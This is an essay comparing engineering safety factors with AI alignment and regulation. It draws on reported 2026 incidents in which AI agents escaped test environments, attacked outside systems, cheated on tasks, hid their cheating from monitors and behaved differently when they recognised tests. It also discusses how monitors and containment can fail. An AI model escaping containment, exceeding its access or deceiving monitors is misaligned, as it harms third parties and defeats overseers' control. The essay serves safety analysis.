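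According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. OpenAI announced its remedies before anyone outside the company had published an assessment of whether they would work.

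### Whether the new rules record their reasons

Anthropic began its own investigation because of OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. The Northridge earthquake likewise led engineers to find older fractures in other steel buildings.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company describes pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and some higher-risk training. It resumed the tests after adding a monitor that blocks suspicious actions as they happen, and it asked outside testers to commit to a set of practices. Both companies gave reasons for most of their changes:

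| New rule | Recorded reason | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitor the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools in training or tests | The monitors were not running on the July tests, and the current ones would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach | Why the requirement starts at that level |
| OpenAI: after a severe alert, pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm | Early warnings did not lead to a prompt response | Why 30 minutes |
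| Anthropic: confirm that every test task can be solved in principle | Agents with impossible tasks look for other ways to finish them | How thorough the check must be |
| Anthropic: tell the model "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access" | Testers made the second statement when it was false, which may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it reached were real | Evidence that the new wording works better |

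The last rule would seem fussy to someone who had not read about the incident, and a later tester might well restore the old wording because it sounds more factual. Kletz wanted each instruction to come with a description of an accident for cases like this, and Anthropic has in effect supplied one.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also ties each group of security changes to something the incident revealed. Some of these reasons are too general to be much use, such as a "need for broader, more consistent visibility". The reasons are also given in a report about the incident, so an employee who has only the internal procedure may never see them, just as an engineer can use AISC's specification without its commentary.

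The monitoring requirement starts at the capability level of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The other was an unreleased research model of comparable scale. OpenAI seems to have based that threshold on the models that had caused trouble, much as the Air Corps chose a safety factor that matched how pilots were already flying. In a few years, engineers will need old test results to know how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was.

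The 30-minute limit would have been ample in July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the recorded attack, its new monitors alerted the security team about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. Staff would have had to decide within about an hour of the escape. But agents that worked fifty times faster could have reached Hugging Face about 40 minutes after escaping, before that deadline.

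OpenAI had already used lessons from the attack to improve its monitoring, so the replay resembles checking a formula against the data used to fit it. The monitoring passed a better test in September, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, the stronger isolation that OpenAI had announced in August did not prevent the escape.

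Anthropic suspected that training tasks that reward cheating, or that a model can't complete honestly, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Although Anthropic was testing its own theory and another AI model simulated the systems under attack, the comparison with the earlier version is stronger evidence of a cause than an account of the incidents alone.

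### Codes, audit laws and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice covers several developers, but it predates these incidents by a year. The AI Act tasks the European AI Office with encouraging and helping to organise revisions, particularly as technical standards emerge. The code already lists a model's ability to get around safeguards among the uncertainties that a safety margin must cover, so the July attack supports that provision and is also a reason to add new ones.

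OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies European and Californian requirements to its own models. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might circumvent oversight. The model that drove the July attack was for internal research only, so the framework applied only if the model fell into the second group. Rules that are mainly about product releases are poorly suited to accidents in the laboratory.

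State legislators have paid particular attention to audits, which would have outsiders do some of this checking. Illinois addresses them in SB 315. In California, the 2025 version of SB 813 provided for private organisations, designated by the state's attorney general, to certify developers, and the 2025 version of AB 1405 provided for a state register of AI auditors. A legislature has to vote again to change a duty written into a statute, whereas a certifying body can update its own criteria. That makes the criteria easier to correct, but the body might also weaken them to attract developers.

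The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader but weaker. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and courts can't enforce it, so a signatory could stop complying even if the text stayed the same.

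Developers are also planning something closer to an engineering code committee. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to set up a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. The committees that write American steel and building rules reserve places for people outside the companies that sell the product. If only AI developers vote on the standards, they will decide how much their own safety work should cost.

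### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them for decisions about training as well as release. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making safety cases before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

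Suppose a developer wants to train agents that use software tools. The main claim might be that the training run is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. Three supporting claims could be that the agents can't reach the internet, that monitors would notice if they did, and that staff could stop them in time. The developer would need evidence for each, such as attempts to break out of the test environment, trials of the monitors, and timed drills.

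If someone later proposed connecting the agents to a new online service, a reviewer could see that the first claim no longer held and that the argument now rested on the other two. A case like this for the July tests would have been weak before the tests began, because agents had already reached the internet in May and nobody had turned on the monitoring of their reasoning.

A safety case therefore requires a developer to write down the reasons for its precautions each time it relies on them. OpenAI's guidelines add a procedure for challenging those reasons. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run, and the managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants staff to record dissenting views before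 training starts. If the run goes wrong, the record would show which objections the managers had rejected.

The proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI as calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceding that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. thezvi thinks that following all the guidelines would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and objects to relying on lists of known problems. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This makes sense from an engineering standpoint, since a crack in a beam is a warning even if the beam still holds.

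A safety case can also become a formality. Its writers usually want the project to go ahead, and they can reuse an old argument without checking that it still applies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case concerns a particular context. An argument that one model is safe is weak evidence that a more capable model is safe.

By 18 November OpenAI had moved beyond a proposal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it advances from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It also states that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Because OpenAI gives these reasons, a later reader can tell what would have to improve before the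 company could relax the ban, though not by how much.

### When to write the rules down

The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI urged Congress in September to pass national rules before the session ends in December. The rules would require testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. In a post quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI argues that common standards would give developers shared definitions of good evidence and agreed minimum safeguards, and would reduce the disadvantage to companies that take more precautions than their competitors.

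Anthropic's experience supports sharing lessons early. In April 2026 it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of them, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. OpenAI's troublesome training runs took place in May and June. If an industry rule had already required such a review, OpenAI might have removed some of the tasks that taught its agents to cheat. Nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack, and Anthropic's models caused incidents despite the review.

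The opposing worry is that a committee will turn an early guess into a standard that is hard to change, as Woolson feared with his fire curve. Anthropic could drop its sixfold buffer quickly because it was only company policy, whereas a legislature might have taken years to change a law.

OpenAI's latest proposal carries this risk. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reports that the company wants shared, adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. It would base them on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the values OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open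 how anyone would enforce the limits.

Even requirements that everyone supports may come too early to work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a blueprint for federal rules, argues that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits and severe-risk tests, depend on steps it doesn't mention. For example, auditors need an agreed standard. If the law requires audits before that standard exists, auditors will have to invent their own, and companies may choose the auditor with the easiest one.

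These objections apply much more strongly to some rules than to others. Checking that a test task can be solved takes little effort, and both companies found reasons to do it, so developers would lose little if the rule turned out to be unnecessary. A limit based on perplexity could stop harmless research or let a dangerous model through, and there is barely any evidence for choosing its value. Incident reporting is the best candidate for an early law, because it doesn't require anyone to know the right limit in advance and would help regulators choose one later. The law would also have to cover failures inside a company's own systems, or the warnings of May 2026 would still have gone unreported.

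## Whether AI alignment could have a safety factor

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The numbers in company policies and laws mostly concern how capable a model is or how much computation went into training it. None compares how well aligned a model is with how well aligned it needs to be, the way a steel rod's safety factor compares strength with load. Whether anyone could write such a factor for alignment depends on what makes the rod's factor work.

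### What a working factor needs

An engineer who gives a rod a factor of 2 relies on five conditions, most of them so ordinary for steel that codes don't mention them:

- The load and the strength have the same unit, so the engineer can divide one by the other.
- Someone has measured how widely each of them varies.
- Extra strength always makes the rod safer.
- When rods fail, people notice, and they survive to correct the rule.
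- The load doesn't respond to the margin. A crate gets no heavier because the rod above it is thick.

Engineers have sometimes managed without one of these conditions. In the Northridge earthquake, beams that were stronger than specified put more force on their welded joints, so extra strength in one part endangered another. The Brooklyn Bridge's wire supplier adapted to the inspections and got bad wire past them, but the cables' safety factor was large enough to compensate. A safety factor can evidently still work when a condition fails, if something limits the damage.

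### Three things a developer could measure

A developer might base a safety factor on a model's average score on a set of behavioural tests, its rate of violations over many trials, or how far its abilities are from a dangerous level.

| What the factor needs | Average test score | Violations per task | Distance below a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | No, because nobody knows what score a use requires | Yes | Partly: compute is a unit, but the dangerous level is unknown |
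| Known scatter | Only between repeated runs | Yes, if the trials are independent | Roughly, from past growth |
| More is always safer | No, since a model can learn the test | Yes, for the violations counted | Mostly |
| Failures seen and survived | Yes, in tests | Yes, for ordinary violations | Not at the dangerous level |
| Load that doesn't adapt | No | No | No, because developers keep building more capable models |

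Suppose a model behaves well in 95% of test scenarios. A bank that wants to use it can't tell whether 95% is enough, because the score doesn't measure how hard the bank's work will push the model towards misbehaving. OpenAI's July 2026 tests suggest that impossible tasks are one source of such pressure. But there is no scale for comparing the pressure from an impossible task with the pressure from, say, a password left in a file.

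The violation rate is a better measure. If a developer can accept one serious violation in 10,000 tasks, and 90,000 independent trials produce none, the true rate is below about 1 in 30,000 with 95% confidence (using the approximation of 3 divided by the number of trials). Dividing the acceptable rate by this upper bound gives a safety factor of 3, and both rates are in the same unit. The developer still has to judge harm separately, since a model that handles a million tasks a day could commit about 33 violations a day at that rate. The trials must also be independent. When about 700 agents joined a single attack in July, they were adopting goals from one another, so counting the attack as 700 separate failures would have been as misleading as counting it as one.

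The measure developers have tried is a model's distance from a dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in effective compute because it couldn't predict where the danger would begin. Even a well-measured buffer of this kind would describe what a model can do, which is only indirectly related to what it will try to do.

In all three cases the load can grow because the margin looks large. A developer that sees a violation rate a third of the allowed limit has a reason to give the model more access and less supervision, conditions under which nobody has tested it. Bridge designers who made each successful type longer and lighter used up their margins in a similar way, but over decades.

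### Safety reserves in machine learning

*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and sorts them into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. A safety factor is a reserve. A fuse is a form of safe fail, because the circuit is harmless after it blows. Möller and Hansson explain these practices through the difference between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. If reserves are useful mainly against uncertainty, a field with poor probability estimates has more reason to use them.

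Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, apply the four categories to systems that learn from data. Developers usually train such a system to make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. This works badly if the cases it meets later are different. Varshney and Alemzadeh use θ for whatever the designer doesn't know about those later cases. R(h, θ) is the expected cost of model h's errors under condition θ, and R\*(θ) is the lowest cost that any model could achieve if the designer knew θ in advance. Their version of a safety factor is the worst ratio between the two:

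largest value, over all θ, of R(h, θ) ÷ R\*(θ)

Imagine two models that detect pedestrians. The figures are the share of pedestrians each one misses:

| | Clear weather, 95% of driving | Fog, 5% of driving | Average | Worst ratio to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 1% | 4% | – | – |
| Model A | 1% | 12% | 1.55% | 3.0 |
| Model B | 1.5% | 6% | 1.73% | 1.5 |

Ordinary training would select model A, which has the lower average error. A designer who wants a reserve would choose model B and accept slightly more errors on clear days.

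This is a mathematical counterpart to a safety reserve, but it differs from the rod's factor in two ways. First, it compares a model with the best attainable model, whereas the rod's factor compares the rod's strength with the strength the job requires. Model B has a ratio of 1.5 and still misses 6% of pedestrians in fog, which may be intolerable. Second, the ratio covers only the conditions the designer thought to include in θ. If nobody listed snow, the ratio doesn't allow for it, whereas a rod's spare steel helps resist any overload.

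Varshney and Alemzadeh also point out that the apparent margin of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can mean very little. A classifier is usually least confident near the boundary between two categories, so distance from the boundary looks like a margin. That is reasonable where the training data contain many examples, but where they contain few or none, the boundary's position depends on the designer's assumptions, and Varshney and Alemzadeh call the distance "fairly meaningless". They recommend always sending cases with rare combinations of features to a person, however confident the classifier is. The concrete shear formula had the same weakness when designers applied it to very thick slabs.

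In their examples, someone can define and count the errors. For a general-purpose AI agent, a developer would first have to write a cost function that distinguishes intended from unintended behaviour in every situation the agent might meet. Much of alignment research exists because nobody can do that yet.

### Whether small failures can supply the data

Engineers learned most of their margins from things that broke, and some AI developers expect to do the same. One of OpenAI's long-standing arguments for releasing models in stages is that the company learns from how they fail. On this view, regular small failures will let developers measure scatter, find weak safeguards and adjust their margins before a large failure is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed how they train and test models soon after discovering the incidents of 2026, which lends this view some support.

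Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes that this will continue to work. In his essay *AGI Ruin*, he argues that researchers will have to succeed "on the first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, which is roughly how science normally proceeds.

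His example comes from the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks used a smooth S-shaped function, the sigmoid, inside each artificial neuron, and the much simpler ReLU became popular only later. A textbook from the future would contain the simple methods that work, but researchers facing the critical try won't have that textbook and will be using the equivalent of sigmoids. Engineering history fits this description well. For example, the shear rule that American engineers wrote after the Wilkins collapse was still badly wrong for thick slabs.

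The disagreement is about whether small failures have the same causes as large ones. If they do, trends across systems of different sizes can warn of large failures. Kani's tests on beams of four depths revealed the size effect in concrete long before anyone broke a strip 4 m deep. Developers could likewise measure how a type of misbehaviour changes from smaller to larger models. But a model that would seize control if it had a good chance may, until it has one, behave exactly like a model that never would. Tests on weaker models would then show no trend. The 2026 incidents are good evidence about agents that cheat openly, but they are poor evidence about a system that waits until it is likely to succeed.

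Yudkowsky's argument is weaker if AI systems become dangerous gradually. A system might be able to do serious but limited harm well before it could kill everyone, and people could survive its failures at that stage and learn from them. He would need to show that this stage will be short or that its failures will mislead researchers. Nobody has evidence that settles how long it will last.

Surviving a failure can also make a system look safer than it is, as happened with the shuttle's eroded O-rings. OpenAI's monitors quickly detected the model that reached the internet in September 2026, but that doesn't prove there was a safety margin. The isolation that was supposed to keep the model offline had failed, and one quick detection gives little idea of how often the monitors would miss.

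### Tests that a model can recognise

A steel rod behaves the same way in a testing machine as in a building, but an AI model may behave differently in a test than in use. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both reported that newer models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. When researchers suppressed or removed that suspicion, some of the models misbehaved more often.

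The effect on a measured rate is easy to calculate if we assume that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Let r be the share of tests it recognises and p its violation rate in real use. The tests then show a rate of

(1 − r) × p

In the earlier example, 90,000 clean trials put the violation rate below 1 in 30,000, a third of the rate the developer had decided to accept, for a safety factor of 3. If the model recognised half of the trials as tests, its true rate could be 1 in 15,000, and the factor would be 1.5. If it recognised two-thirds, the factor would be exactly 1. At nine-tenths, the true rate could be 1 in 3,000, more than three times the accepted rate. More trials don't help, because they reduce only random error.

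A margin could therefore cover test recognition if someone can put an upper limit on r. Developers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may recognise other tests without mentioning it. They can make tests more realistic or replay tasks from real use. They can also watch the model in actual use, where there is no test to recognise, though they will count only the violations their monitors catch.

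The bias doesn't always run in the same direction. A model that mistakes the real world for an exercise, as Claude may have done in the incidents Anthropic reported in July, may do things it would otherwise avoid.

Engineers have faced the same problem with people, as when Celotex's fire test included undisclosed boards. An inspector could have taken that test wall apart and compared it with the product. A developer has no equally direct way to check that a model has the same dispositions in use as it had in the test, even though the model file is the same.

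### Measures that weaken when developers train on them

A test score can mislead even when the model doesn't recognize the test. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 versions of a model and keeps the one with the best safety score. Each score is the version's true safety plus an error in the test, and both follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. On average, the winner's score will be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, but its true safety will be only about 2.3 above. Half of the apparent improvement is test error, because picking the highest score favors versions whose scores were raised by error.

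In this example the winner is still safer than average, so selection has weakened the measure without destroying it. The result can be worse if training directly rewards the model for a high score, since the model may learn to produce the error. OpenAI found in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A developer who relied on the number of visible confessions would have taken the drop for progress. METR described a similar pressure when it concluded that the main goal of the agents in the July attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

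A partial remedy is to keep some tests out of training and selection. In the example, an independent test of the winner would give an average score of 2.3 and expose the difference. A reserved test becomes less independent each time a developer sees a bad result on it, changes the model and tests again, because its results then play a larger part in choosing the model.

A steel mill that optimises for strength in a tensile test produces strong steel, because steel can hardly do well in the test without being strong. An AI model has more ways to do well in a behavioural test without being aligned, so a higher score is reassuring only to the extent that the developer can rule them out.

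### A margin against an opponent who adapts

For more than twenty-five years, cryptographers have built safety margins into their designs against opponents who study a design to find its weakest point. The best-known margin is in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's stored and transmitted data. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a lookup table, shuffles and mixes the bytes, and adds material from the key.

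Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed the cipher, explained the number of rounds in *The Rijndael Block Cipher* (1999). They knew of no attack that could break more than six rounds with less work than trying every key, and "added 4 rounds as a security margin". They gave two reasons for choosing four. After two rounds, every bit depends on every bit of the input, so four more rounds amount to an extra layer of complete mixing at each end. Also, the best attack they knew followed a pattern through four rounds to break six, and would need a pattern through eight to break ten in the same way. Their explanation takes less than a page and includes the hazard, the attacks known at the time and the method of choosing the number.

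The ratio was then 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67, which happens to equal AISC's factor for steel in tension. It's now 10 ÷ 7, or 1.43, because seven rounds is the most that anyone has broken in a key-recovery attack, according to Sun, List and Zhang (2026). On the full ten rounds, the best attack is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Attackers can make progress without breaking more rounds of a cipher. Since 2013 the best seven-round attack of its type on AES had needed work equal to about 2⁹⁹ encryptions. Nasr and Carlini reduce this to between about 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹ in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, using an idea that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model produced in July 2026. The older attack guesses some bytes of the key, uses them to undo the outer rounds, and looks up what remains in an enormous table of results that the middle rounds can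 produce. It has to try all 256 values for one of those bytes. The new attack computes a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whatever that byte is, so it doesn't need to guess the byte.

The fingerprint exploits the lookup table in AES, which follows an algebraic formula. Daemen and Rijmen had warned in 1999 that such a simple formula could help attackers, and had added a step to complicate it. A day after Anthropic announced its result, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, which improves the same 2013 attack in a different way but exploits the same part of the table. They wrote that this part's usefulness for such attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined".

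None of this endangers anyone's data. The attack needs about 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen blocks of text encrypted under one key, and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take some 20 trillion years. When Nasr and Carlini rebalance the attack to need less data, its largest resource requirement falls only from 2⁹⁹ to about 2⁹⁶. They could not run the whole attack, so they tested its components, ran it from start to finish on a miniature cipher, and recovered 50 out of 50 keys on seven-round AES after skipping the two steps that no computer can perform.

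Other margins have shrunk much faster. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message, and the US standards institute NIST is considering it for protection against quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the same model found an attack on it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026), the attack uses a symmetry that nobody had exploited. Anthropic's estimate of the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of 67 million, and its program should take less than four hours on one large server. For the next size up, the estimate fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations, which is still far too many to carry out. The smallest version exists only for attackers to practise on, so its failure harmed nobody.

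### What makes the cryptographic unit work

Cryptography can have a safety factor without meeting the condition that the load must not adapt. Attack and defence are both measured in operations, and physics limits how many operations an attacker can perform. A designer can also add strength with much less computation than an attacker needs to overcome it. One extra key bit doubles the work of trying every key. In behavioural testing, by contrast, showing that a violation rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials.

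The cipher is also fixed and public, so thousands of people can attack the same cipher that everyone uses. They can practise on versions with five, six or seven rounds to see how the difficulty rises, and breaking one of those harms nobody. They can confirm that an attack succeeded by testing the recovered key. NIST also revisits the margin. Its *Review of the AES* made the cipher the first standard to go through a new review process, because advances in cryptography may affect the security of older standards.

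Measuring a safety margin in rounds also has weaknesses. A cipher that few people have attacked will seem to have a larger margin than one that many people have attacked. No theorem guarantees that the next idea will break only one more round, and HAWK shows how much of a margin a single idea can remove. AES's margin has held because skilled people kept trying to reduce it and mostly failed.

Alignment currently has no equivalent unit, but developers could copy part of the method. They could switch off a system's safeguards one at a time, as cryptographers remove rounds, and record how many must be off before expert attackers or a hostile model get through. Suppose an agent has four safeguards: instructions, isolation from the internet, an automatic monitor and human review. If attackers get through when only one is on, whichever it is, but never when any two are on, the system has two safeguards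 to spare. OpenAI made a roughly similar comparison when it ran tests like those of July with its standard instructions and software controls restored.

Such a count would measure the safeguards around a model, so it would be a margin for containment more than for alignment. It would also be less reliable than a count of rounds. Two safeguards can miss the same failure, for instance if the monitor is a copy of the model it monitors. Developers might also be tempted to drop a later safeguard once an earlier one improves. Hansson warns against this in *Safe Design* with the example of the *Titanic*, whose watertight compartments did not justify carrying too few lifeboats.

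The attackers matter as much as the layers. In early runs of the AES project, the model concluded that people had already studied the cipher too thoroughly to leave an easy improvement. The researchers rejected easier targets and persisted, and three days later one run produced the central idea. Nasr and Carlini then spent nearly a month checking it. If a developer asks a model to find holes in an AI system's safeguards and it reports none, the developer has learned fairly little, and even less if the model has a reason not to report one.
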